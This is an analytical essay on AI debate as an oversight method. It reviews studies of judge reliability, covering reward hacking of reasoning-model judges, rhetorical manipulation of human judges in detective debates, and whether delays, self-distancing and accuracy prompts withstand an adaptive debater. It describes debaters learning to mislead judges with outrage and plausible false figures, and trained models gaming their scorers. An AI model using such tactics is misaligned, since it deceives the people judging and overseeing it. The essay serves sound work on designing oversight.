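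Let p be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution and r the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On average, a correct solution earns p − r more reward than a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions whenever p > r, even if both are small. These invented figures show how the solver's accuracy can rise while the judge's falls sharply.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
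| Solutions that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Judge accepts a correct solution (p) | 90% | 20% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution (r) | 40% | 5% |
| Reward for being correct (p − r) | 50 points | 15 points |
| Judge's accuracy | 78% | 35% |

Late in training, the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and rejects 95% of wrong ones. Because 80% of the solutions are correct, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 35%. The smaller reward for being correct makes learning slower and noisier, but correct solutions still get more reward on average than wrong ones.

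The published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the solver could already do most of these problems, which they think is why the researchers restricted how long it could reason. So part of the rise in accuracy may come from the solver recovering an ability it already had.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a dishonest critic for a similar reason. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so they mostly don't mind what the critic does as long as the solver improves. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help anyone who acts on the verdict. If the health service moves the £24 million based on the judge's decision, a judge that rejects correct claims does direct harm.

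Even in training, the reasoning fails if rhetoric works better against the truth than against a falsehood. Suppose a screening programme prevents a hundred deaths a year, and a solver can answer either a hundred or ten. A critic can attack the true answer as a cold calculation that condemns forty children, but has no equally stirring attack on the false one. If the judge then accepts the true answer in 30% of debates and the false one in 45%, p is smaller than r, and training teaches the solver to say ten. In mathematics, a wrong solution usually gives the critic more to attack than a right one does, but this isn't guaranteed for moral questions.

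A test with untrained debaters could easily miss an attack in the last turn. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates about code and logic between debaters that had not been trained to win. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. Their tasks and models differ from those of Wells and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that turns that look harmless before training may become harmful after it.

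### Judges that reason before they score

The nearest AI counterpart to a person who deliberates is a judge that reasons before it decides. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when other models train against such a judge. Their experiments involved no debate. A model responded to ordinary requests, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 9.

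The researchers used scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, some by giving a score directly and some by reasoning first. Then they trained other models to get high scores from the small judges, and had the large model score the results.

Every model trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first ended up hacking it. The small judge's scores climbed towards 9 while the large model's scores eventually fell, and making the small judge bigger only delayed this. When the judge reasoned first, the large model's scores kept rising too. Hacking was worst with judges that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens (word fragments) and milder with those that used about 200, and the best results came from judges that used nearly 1,000.

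But when the researchers read the responses, they found that much of this success was false. The models had stopped doing what users asked and instead gave a stock kind of response that included assurances of its own quality. The large model scored these responses highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern. One of the trained models also misled a third judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark with different questions and a different scoring method. There, the trained model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

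These results give mixed support for using a delay. The judges that thought for longer resisted the simple exploits, but further training found outputs that still fooled them. The benefit also depended on how the judge had learned to reason. Judges that copied the large model's reasoning did well, whereas those that learned by trial and error were fooled by the same simple hacking as judges that didn't reason. More time may likewise do little for a person who spends it rehearsing a first reaction. However, the trained models had no opponent to point out that the response didn't answer the request.

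On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of judge performed almost equally well. One that scored outright reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement with the standard, and a smaller one that reasoned first reached 0.89. The large difference between them appeared only when models trained against them, so a test using only fixed responses would not have shown it. The misleading responses also emerged late. Scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster, so a test that stopped at step 500 would have missed the change.

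### People judging detective debates

None of these experiments trained a debater against human judges. In a study by a different team, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 369 people judged debates in which the AI debaters followed instructions to use rhetorical tactics. In each debate, two AI models described the scene from a detective story with a known solution, accused different suspects and then rebutted each other. Each person judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit.

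The researchers built 68 debates from four stories. Each story had one plain version and sixteen manipulated ones, one for each combination of four tactics, two sides and two variants. The tactics were anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on early information), disguised fallacies, jargon and padding. In half of the manipulated versions the side accusing the culprit used the tactic, and in the other half the side accusing an innocent person did, which separates the tactic's effect on the judge from the effect of arguing for the truth.

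The researchers lightly selected the arguments for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they regenerated it. The debates they kept also moved people, so some of what works on AI judges probably works on human ones.

The shift of 8.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. It is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used a tactic and how often they chose it when its opponent did, so switching the tactic from one side to the other would change about 17 verdicts in 100. Padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, followed by anchoring at 9.2, jargon at 7.2 and fallacies at 7.1. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. The study also found no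 evidence that the four differed, so it gives designers no basis for banning one tactic and ignoring the rest.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any tactic. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Within each story the same side always opened, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories it opened were easier, that would explain some of the 22-point gap between 63% and 41%.

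Still, the critic's last-turn attack would suggest the opposite result. The side that spoke second in the detective debates also had the last word, and it did worse. An AI judge that reads a transcript in an instant may give undue weight to its final lines, whereas a person may form a theory of the crime early and fit the rest to it. A designer who switches to human judges therefore can't assume that the last turn is still the riskiest, and when a debater tries to provoke outrage, the riskiest turn may be the opening.

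Only 88 people (30%) correctly identified which side had used a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the tactic may have helped them discount it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting people on their guard, and people who had just voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased. Among the 242 people who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. The cause is uncertain here too, because careful judges may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to reach the correct verdict.

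Two features of the procedure distantly resemble the checks. People had to spend a minimum time on each turn, and the bonus gave them a reason to care about accuracy. The tactics still worked, but everyone judged with these features in place, so the study can't show whether the tactics would have worked better without them.

### From mathematics to moral questions

None of these studies used the three checks or trained a debater on a subject that invites outrage. The critics' emotive language was about bad proofs, not wronged people, so how far the findings apply here is partly a matter of judgement. It seems safe to assume that training will override the designer's instructions to the debaters, because this follows from how rewards work and has little to do with the subject. A debater also seems likely to learn to provoke outrage if outrage reliably wins.

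The particular tricks are less likely to carry over. Capitals may have impressed a small AI judge, or at least not put it off. A person might see them as a sign of a weak case, and a debater trained on human verdicts would then learn to avoid them. Outrage that works on people could look restrained, so a tester who searches transcripts for shouting might find nothing and would do better to compare the verdicts. The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than the ones in these experiments, and may find weaknesses that the earlier models missed.

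On moral questions, the judge also lacks a protection it had in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no objective answer exists, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues don't treat their results as evidence about less clear-cut subjects.

An honest debater can't be relied on to compensate for this. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic, rewarding it for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Knowing the truth was evidently easier than getting the judge to accept it, even though this judge had no feelings about the answer.

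Kenton and colleagues suggest that experiments on less clear-cut tasks could use a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This calls for caution, because Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model in this way and the trained models misled it too. In the health-service debate, a tester can use the budget papers instead, because training against the judge can't change the figures in them.

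## Whether delay and self-distancing hold up against a prepared debater

Protocol designers use delays and self-distancing instructions to weaken a human judge's anger before the verdict. A debater can counter both by linking the anger to a reason or principle that the judge will still hold after the anger fades. In the health-service debate, a judge who favours the drug because the other side seems heartless may reconsider the next day, but one who favours it because a health service must not withdraw treatment from children it is keeping alive will still have that reason, and may have become surer of it.

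So besides showing that the checks calm people down, designers need to find out whether calmer people judge more accurately, and how much their accuracy depends on what the debater has given them to think about. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem with people reading headlines, playing economic games or imagining a friend's troubles.

### Time to think

Some of the best evidence for a delay comes from research on news. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked about a thousand people whether political headlines, half of them false, described real events accurately. One group answered twice. They first answered within seven seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left little room for thought. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no time limit. With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as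 many of the true ones. This happened whether or not the headline suited their politics, so they weren't simply using the time to defend their own side.

However, the experiment compared a rushed answer with an unhurried one. A human judge has usually read the whole debate at a normal pace before a delay begins, so the delay has to improve on a judgement that was already unhurried. Also, no debater was trying to mislead the participants.

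Another group answered only once, without hurry. On headlines that went against their politics, they believed fewer false ones and more true ones than people who gave a rushed answer and then reconsidered. Those who reconsidered had partly stuck with their rushed answers. Bago and colleagues saw a similar effect with politically neutral headlines, but not with headlines that suited people's politics. Collecting a provisional verdict before the delay could therefore make the delay less effective.

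Extra time can also change moral verdicts. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Some students had to answer within eight seconds, and others had to wait three minutes before answering. In dilemmas such as whether to throw somebody out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat, students rejected the harmful act 52% of the time when rushed and 31% of the time after the wait. Another group, who spent three minutes on a distraction and then answered by intuition, also rejected it 31% of the time, so the delay may have mattered more than the deliberation.

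Extra time made a reliable difference only when somebody had to use force on a person as the means of saving the others, not when the harm was a side effect or the act was as remote as pressing a switch. Moving money from a drug to a screening programme is closer to pressing a switch, so a delay might not change the moral part of that verdict. A debater could also describe the decision as killing forty children to pay for the screening, which makes the harm sound like a means. The samples were small, and other researchers have had trouble replicating the effects of time pressure on such dilemmas.

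More time may not make a judge better at telling a strong moral argument from a weak one. In one experiment, a strong defence of incest between consenting adult siblings persuaded readers more than a weak one only if they had time to reflect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two larger repeats, with 347 and 717 Czech students, in which some had two minutes to think and others had none. Neither repeat found that the time made people more sensitive to the strength of the argument. Two minutes is much less than a day, but the result suggests that time helps more with claims people can check against what they know than with arguments about right and wrong.

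### Waits that bring harsher punishment

In some experiments, people who had longer to think punished others more. One series used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. After each round, players could pay to punish their partner, and every cent they spent took ten cents from the partner. The researchers wanted to know the probability, P, that a player who had cooperated would punish a partner for exploiting them. Players who don't punish for that reason may still punish regardless of what the partner did, with probability b, so the observed rate of punishment for exploiting partners is P + (1 − P)b. If P is 50% and b is 10%, the rate is 55%.

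In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit lowered P and raised b, so hurried players punished more indiscriminately. In the second, with 508 people, some players had to wait 30 seconds and think before deciding whether to punish, and this raised P. The wait also made players who had tried to exploit a partner more willing to punish one who did the same. In the third, all 527 players had to wait, but some were told to think about whether punishment would be profitable and others about how fair the partner had been. P was higher among those who thought about fairness.

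The third experiment is the most worrying for a designer because debaters supply much of what a judge thinks about during a wait. But punishment in the game cost the players money, while a human judge in a debate pays nothing for a harsh verdict. Time to think may have helped the players overcome their reluctance to pay. Thirty seconds is also probably too short for much anger to fade.

Across five experiments in *Retribution And Emotional Regulation*, Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011) found that delays reduced punishment by reducing negative feelings, but the effect depended on how people spent the time. A delay led people with a distracting task to punish less and people who dwelt on their feelings to punish more. It made no difference to those who tried to reinterpret what had happened. The experiments included onlookers as well as people who had been treated badly, so the findings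 may well extend to judges.

Kundro, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2023), in *Time and Punishment*, studied much longer delays and found that they led to harsher punishment. Across 160,772 decisions, mostly felony sentences in Cook County, Illinois, along with misconduct cases against New York police officers, punishments were more severe when more time had passed since the crime or complaint. Slow cases may differ from quick ones in ways the records don't show, so the researchers also ran six experiments with 6,029 adults.

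The Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time* describes an experiment in which 450 people read about a shoplifter arrested either within 24 hours or after 30 days. They recommended an average of 10 months in prison after the quick arrest and just over 12 months after the slow one. Both groups were about equally outraged, and the difference in sentences came from how unfair the delay seemed. In Scientific American's *Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing*, Kundro and co-authors explain that people felt the offender had gained from the extra time, even when a court backlog caused the delay.

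In another experiment, people could recommend an additional fine for a vandal who would go to prison either the next day or six months later. If the sentencing judge hadn't known about the delay, they recommended an average of $1,650 more for the long wait than for the short one ($2,550 versus $900). If the judge had already allowed for the delay, the difference was $50 ($840 versus $790).

The participants read the story and answered at once, and only the time the offender had gone unpunished varied. The results therefore don't show that waiting between hearing the arguments and deciding makes a person harsher. *Unraveling the Neurocognitive Mechanisms of Delayed Punishment*, a brain-imaging preprint, has the same limitation. It reports that onlookers punished most crimes more severely when the punishment came late, whereas people who imagined themselves as the victim did not.

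The results conflict much less once the tasks are set side by side.

| Experiments | Where the extra time came | What people decided | Effect of more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bago and colleagues | Before reconsidering a rushed answer | Whether a headline was accurate | Less belief in false headlines |
| Prisoner's Dilemma series | Between an offence and the chance to punish | Whether to pay to punish a partner | More punishment, especially when thinking about fairness |
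| Wang and colleagues | Between a provocation and the chance to punish | How much to punish | Less punishment after distraction, more after dwelling on feelings |
| Kundro and colleagues | Between a crime and its punishment, in a story or a case file | How severe a sentence or fine should be | More punishment, because the wait seemed unfair |

Time can help people work out whether a claim is true, but it can also harden their view of what somebody deserves. The judge in the health-service debate has to decide both questions. If the debater for the screening directs the judge's anger at the drug's manufacturer, it could add that the company has overcharged patients for six years without consequence. The research by Kundro and colleagues suggests that the judge would hold those six years against the company. A debater might also present the protocol's delay as a further wrong to the children.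 An easy safeguard, suggested by the experiment with the vandal, is to tell the judge that the drug stays funded during the wait and that nobody loses anything.

### What people find when they check

A delay of a day also gives a human judge time to look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*. They had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants read GPT-4's answer, said how confident they were, spent about 20 minutes researching online and then gave a final judgement. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

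Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted all the AI's answers. The same AI also wrote a list of points to check for half of the participants, but the list didn't make them more accurate.

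When participants explained their decisions, many said that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. How reasonable this is depends on how likely their search was to find a contradiction. Suppose a person thinks the AI's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer 10% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. After finding nothing, the person should raise the chance to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9), or 77%. If the search would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, the chance rises to 94%. Someone who searches for 20 minutes in an unfamiliar subject may feel 94% sure when only 77% is justified.

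A delay has a serious weakness, because an adaptive debater can choose claims that a likely search will confirm. The claim about ten lives is one of these, since a search would find the report on the pilot.

A debate does have one advantage over the main experiment, because the opponent can tell the judge which document to read. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four questions each. Those who could talk to an AI were right 69% of the time, while those who also read short arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The AI alone scored 75%. This only weakly suggests that opposing arguments help, and people who read them still did no better than the AI.

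### Whether early anger fades

A debater that expects a delay might put its most provocative material at the start. The anger may fade before the verdict but still affect it by changing how the judge interprets the evidence. A human judge who is furious after the opening statement may treat the correction from ten lives to a hundred as an excuse, and the next day may remember only that the screening side's figures seemed unreliable. By then the judge is calm and has little reason to suspect that anger influenced that impression.

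The evidence for this is indirect. In the headline experiments, people partly stuck to their quick first answers, and in the study by Recchia and colleagues, people interpreted their own research in favour of an answer they had already seen. The side that spoke first also had an advantage in the detective debates. But none of these experiments provoked outrage. The findings of Wang and colleagues about people who dwelt on their feelings suggest that early anger may not fade if the judge keeps returning to it.

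Memory could also help the debater. In the "sleeper effect", a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget why they distrusted it before they forget the message. A judge who waits a day may remember the figure of ten and forget that the other side disputed it. Even a correction that people remember doesn't always work. Bago and colleagues point to the continued influence effect, in which people go on believing misinformation after a retraction, and suggest that researchers test whether deliberation weakens it. Giving the judge the full transcript during the wait should at least reduce the forgetting.

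The benefit of a delay depends on how long each kind of persuasion lasts. Suppose an appeal lowers the judge's accuracy by D percentage points straight after the debate, and this effect halves every h days. After t days, D × 2^(−t/h) points remain. In an invented example, the effect of anger halves every six hours and the effect of a misleading reason halves every thirty days. One debater uses only anger, which initially lowers the judge's accuracy by 16 points. Another uses less anger, which initially lowers it by 8 points, and adds a misleading reason, which lowers it by another 6.

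| Accuracy lost | No delay | One-day delay | Two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger alone | 16 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Anger and a reason | 14 points | 6.4 points | 5.8 points |

With no delay, anger alone lowers judges' accuracy more than anger combined with a reason, so a debater who doesn't know about the delay uses anger alone. A debater who adapts to a one-day delay also gives the judge a reason. If judges who hear neither appeal are right 70% of the time, accuracy is 54% with no delay. A one-day delay raises it to 69% against the unaware debater, but only to about 64% against the adaptive one, so adaptation removes about five points of the apparent 15-point gain. The delay is still worthwhile, but extending it to two days raises accuracy against the adaptive debater by little more than half a point.

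These figures assume that anger and reasons fade separately and steadily, which may not be true of real judges. A judge who spends the day collecting support for a misleading reason could end up more convinced of it than at the start. A tester can check for this by asking some judges for a verdict at once and others after the delay, and asking both groups what they believe about the screening programme's yield.

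### Reasons that outlast the feeling

Thinking about reasons seems to make people give more weight to moral rules. In three experiments reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), people who thought about the reasons for their choices when judging moral dilemmas were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons didn't change their sensitivity to consequences, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

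This would help a debater that had restated outrage as a principle. A judge who spent the delay thinking about reasons might give more weight to the rule against withdrawing treatment, but no more to the difference between forty lives and a hundred.

The finding seems to contradict Suter and Hertwig, whose students gave fewer rule-based answers when they had more time. Differences in what the studies measured may explain part of this. A person who refuses to sacrifice one life for several may care strongly about the rule, care little about the numbers or be reluctant to act. Suter and Hertwig counted all such refusals together, while the later experiments separated the three influences. The tasks also differed, since people given three minutes don't have to spend them thinking about their reasons. A delay with no instruction could have either effect, depending on how the judge spends it.

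A principle that the judge still accepts after a night's sleep may be correct. If a debater responds to the delay by dropping its insults and arguing that the health service has a special duty to patients already in its care, the debate has arguably improved. The delay has failed only if the judge accepts the principle because of anger that has since faded, or because of a false belief about the consequences of following it. Somebody might refuse to withdraw treatment from forty children to save ten people, but agree to do it to save a hundred. A judge who has the wrong figure can't tell whether they would refuse or agree in the actual case.

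### Stepping back from somebody else's dispute

Self-distancing modestly reduces emotional responses. A meta-analysis of 102 results from 48 studies estimated the reduction at g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.36), where g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If feelings in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person who steps back feels less strongly than about 60% of people who don't, compared with 50% if self-distancing had no effect.

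Self-distancing had a larger effect when people both pictured an event and put it into words than when they only pictured it or only changed their pronouns. A judge who only reads "How would an outsider see it?" may therefore benefit less than one who has to write a few sentences from that point of view.

Much of the research on self-distancing concerns people's own troubles, whereas a debate judge is already an outsider. In the closest comparison, *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked 104 students in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Students showed more of what they call wise reasoning about the friend's situation than about their own. This includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's perspectives.

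In the next experiment, with 120 students, some thought about the problem in the first person, using "I" even when imagining the friend's feelings. Others used the name of the person concerned and third-person pronouns. The third-person view helped people reason about their own relationship, which removed the gap between how they reasoned about their own problem and a friend's. It didn't help people who were thinking about the friend. But in a further experiment, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal, a third-person view did help with somebody else's problem. The effect was small, and when the age groups were considered separately, it was significant only among younger adults.

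For outsiders, one experiment found no benefit and another found a small one. The instruction could help a debate judge less or more than it helps a friend. A judge usually has no personal tie to the children, which leaves less for the instruction to correct. But a debater can draw the judge in by describing the ward from a parent's point of view, much as a lawyer might ask jurors to put themselves in the victim's place, and that gives the instruction something to correct. An adaptive debater could instead leave out the ward and argue calmly from a misleading figure, and stepping back would do little to counter that.

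Practice may make self-distancing more effective. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 555 people in total. In one, people kept a diary for a month about each day's most significant experience. By the end, those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about conflicts with others. The other experiment lasted a week and gave a similar result. A health service with a permanent panel of judges could offer such training. But the diaries again concerned people's own lives, and wise reasoning isn't the same as accuracy. A judge can consider everyone's perspective and still wrongly believe that the screening saves only ten people a year.

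### Anger, disgust and distance

Moral outrage combines anger and disgust, and distance may affect them differently. In *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction*, Moran and Eyal (2022) combined 230 results on distance and 98 on abstraction. People gain distance by viewing an event as if it were far away or happening to somebody else, and they think abstractly when they consider its general meaning instead of its concrete details. Moran and Eyal distinguish low-level emotions, such as the basic ones, from high-level emotions, such as the self-conscious ones, which depend on more abstract appraisals.

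Distance weakened low-level emotions by g = 0.64 and high-level ones by 0.29. Abstract thinking weakened low-level emotions by 0.20 and made high-level ones slightly stronger, though that increase wasn't statistically significant. An instruction that leads a judge to think about general principles could therefore work less well than one that only creates distance.

Psychologists usually count anger as a basic emotion, which would make it low-level. Disgust is harder to place. *The level of construal involved in the elicitation of core versus moral disgust* separates disgust at things like spoiled food from disgust at a broken moral rule, and predicts that moral disgust depends more on abstract thinking. In two experiments with 854 people, *Are Members of Political Out-Groups More Morally or Physically Disgusting?* found that disgust at political opponents behaved like moral disgust. Outrage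 is probably partly low-level and partly high-level. Stepping back should reduce the anger more than the disgust, and thinking about principles may not change the disgust. This is an inference from how researchers classify the two emotions.

Studies of moral judgement don't settle whether psychological distance makes people judge wrongs more harshly or more mildly. Gong and Medin found that abstract thinking reduced moral outrage (*Construal levels and moral judgment*). But Eyal, Liberman and Trope found that people judged wrongs more severely from a distance, because they thought more in terms of moral principles (*Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, 2008). Žeželj and Jokić repeated both kinds of experiment (*Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, 2014). Distance in time had no systematic effect. Abstract thinking made judgements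 milder, as Gong and Medin had found, but social distance made them harsher, as in the 2008 study.

Asking the judge to imagine how somebody in another country would see the debate creates social distance, which might both calm the judge and make the verdict harsher. Disgust could be part of the reason. In *So gross and yet so far away*, people's sensitivity to disgust predicted their judgements of distant wrongs more strongly than of near ones, while their tendency to anger showed no such difference.

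Many of these predictions assume that distance makes people think more abstractly, and that assumption is now in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* tested it across multiple labs with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, and found only limited support. Social distance appeared to make thinking less abstract, but the effect vanished when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. A designer would do better to choose an instruction's wording by comparing the verdicts that different wordings produce than by relying on this theory.

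### The health-service debate under both checks

Suppose the unaware debater for the drug opens with a child's last weeks, calls the screening proposal "killing by spreadsheet" and mentions the pilot's ten lives only in passing. The adaptive debater is milder. It opens with the duty to patients already in care, then argues that the health service would break this duty for the sake of ten lives. It cites the pilot report, where the judge can find the figure. Each debater's opponent says the full programme would save a hundred people a year.

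| Check and debater | Step with some evidence behind it | Step that is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, unaware debater | Anger fades if the judge does something else during the wait, as in the games studied by Wang and colleagues | The calmer judge reads the budget papers fairly and accepts the figure of a hundred |
| Delay, adaptive debater | Thinking about reasons gives moral rules more weight, and a weak search can make people surer of a wrong answer | Both effects occur in one debate, and the debater learns to combine them |
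| Self-distancing, unaware debater | Stepping back weakens emotion a little, though the benefit to outsiders is uncertain | The judge gives the people saved by screening as much thought as the children |
| Self-distancing, adaptive debater | Social distance can make moral judgements harsher, though few experiments have tested this | The imagined outsider accepts the principle and compares forty lives with ten |

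Both checks have a reasonable chance of helping against the debater that doesn't know about them, because it persuades mainly through anger. The delay probably helps more if the judge goes home and thinks about something else, although that leaves less time for the budget papers. A self-distancing instruction takes less time and is probably weaker. Using both might help further, but these experiments didn't test the combination in a debate.

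The adaptive debater does most of its damage through the false belief that the programme would save ten people rather than a hundred, and neither delay nor self-distancing corrects that belief directly. After waiting a day and picturing a stranger abroad reading the same arguments, a judge may calmly conclude that nobody should let forty children die to save ten people, which would be sensible if the figure of ten were right. The delay does give the judge a second chance to check the figure of a hundred, if the opponent has shown where it appears in the budget papers. But a judge who has already dismissed that figure in anger may spend the extra day finding the ten in the pilot report.

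## Whether accuracy prompts hold up against a prepared debater

Unlike a delay or a self-distancing instruction, an accuracy prompt targets a human judge's false beliefs about the facts. Researchers have tried such prompts on millions of social media users and found that they slightly reduce the spread of false news. They will probably help less in a debate, because the protocol already asks the judge for a verdict, so a reminder may add little, and because a debater can get around the prompt by making only true statements.

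### Why people share headlines they don't believe

People might share false news because they believe it, because they care more about something else, such as their party, or because they care about the truth but aren't thinking about it when they share. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) compared these explanations and argued that the last, inattention, matters most.

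In the first experiment, 1,015 Americans saw 36 headlines, half of them false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was only 6 points more likely to consider sharing true headlines than false ones. One false headline reported the arrest of more than 500 migrants with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

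In later experiments, some participants received an accuracy prompt that consisted only of rating the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly for another study. Participants then said which of 24 political headlines they would share. In two of these experiments, the gap between sharing of true and false headlines was at least twice as large with the prompt as without it. Prompted participants said they would share fewer false headlines and about as many true ones.

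An accuracy prompt adds no knowledge, so it should work best on claims people can already tell are false. Pennycook and colleagues found that the less believable a headline had seemed to people in earlier tests, the more the prompt reduced sharing of it, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. The prompt would therefore protect judges much less against a debater whose false claims sound plausible than against one whose claims sound absurd.

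### A small effect that keeps appearing

The same research group later pooled 20 of its own experiments, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy prompts reduced the average intention to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, or about 10%, and had no clear effect on true ones (0.396 to 0.404). The gap between true and false headlines grew from 0.055 to 0.095, a large proportional increase from a small base. In the studies that measured attentiveness, the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks showed no significant improvement.

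Other researchers doubted that prompts worked on American conservatives. The two camps jointly analysed 21 studies with 27,828 participants in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024). They analysed the data in 70 ways, and every time the prompts made Republicans or conservatives more discerning. In half of the analyses, the size of the effect depended significantly on people's politics. When the prompt consisted of rating a single headline, it worked better on Democrats. Human judges on a politically mixed panel could therefore all benefit from a prompt, though perhaps not equally.

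Accuracy prompts have weaker effects in everyday social media use. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports a trial with 33 million Facebook users, some of whom saw reminders about accuracy instead of ordinary ads. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder lowered the probability of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. Over three weeks, with about three reminders per person, there was no detectable effect. In a second trial, on Twitter, recent sharers of misinformation who were sent about three reminders a day posted 3.7% less low-quality content than a control group, and the estimated reduction for those who actually saw a reminder was 6.3%. Neither trial showed an effect on people who hadn't recently shared misinformation.

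A human judge can't scroll past an instruction as easily as an advertisement, so these figures may understate what a prompt would do in a debate. How quickly the effect fades is more of a concern, because if a protocol also imposes a one-day delay, a prompt given before the wait may have worn off by the verdict. Repeating the prompt after the wait takes almost no effort.

Prompts also seem to do little about people's preference for news that suits them. In *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, Pit reanalysed data from a study of COVID-19 headlines in 16 countries. Without a prompt, people's ability to share true headlines and withhold false ones measured 0.73 on Pit's scale, and the prompt added 0.11. People were much worse at this when headlines suited their attitudes to vaccination (an estimated effect of −0.43), and the prompt didn't reduce that effect. This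 conflicts with the pooled analysis of 20 experiments, which found prompts slightly more effective for politically congenial headlines, though the two analyses measured congeniality differently. If Pit's result carries over, a prompt would make a judge who already sympathises with the children a little more careful with everyone's claims, but no fairer to the screening side.

### When the judge is already asked for a verdict

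All of these figures concern sharing. People sharing a headline usually haven't been asked whether it is true, but debate judges often have. In an experiment closer to the judge's position, Pennycook and colleagues asked some of their 710 participants to assess each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. From the results, they attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to a preference for sharing headlines despite knowing they were false.

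Asking a judge to say which side is right already removes much of the inattention that an accuracy prompt is meant to correct. In the experiment, about two-thirds of the errors not caused by inattention came from mistaken belief and one-third from preference, and a prompt doesn't correct either.

In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, Bell and Buchner (2024) tested whether a question's wording can work as an accuracy prompt. They asked 451 people, mostly German students, about true and false statements. Some questions began "To the best of your knowledge", which encourages people to think about accuracy, and others began "Would you consider". The first wording made people more discerning about what they would share, but it made no significant difference when the question was already about accuracy.

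How much an accuracy prompt can add therefore depends on the question the judge is given. "Which debater gave the correct figure?" is already a question about accuracy. A prompt can add more when the question is "Should the health service keep funding the drug?", because a judge can decide that without considering whether either side told the truth.

Motivation may affect even judgements of truth. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) paid people for judging political headlines correctly (*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*). Payment improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly by making people more willing to believe true news that favoured the other party. But *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* found that partisan belief was resistant to payment when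 the messages were research findings few participants were likely to have heard of, half of them reversed to make them false. Debate judges usually face similarly unfamiliar claims.

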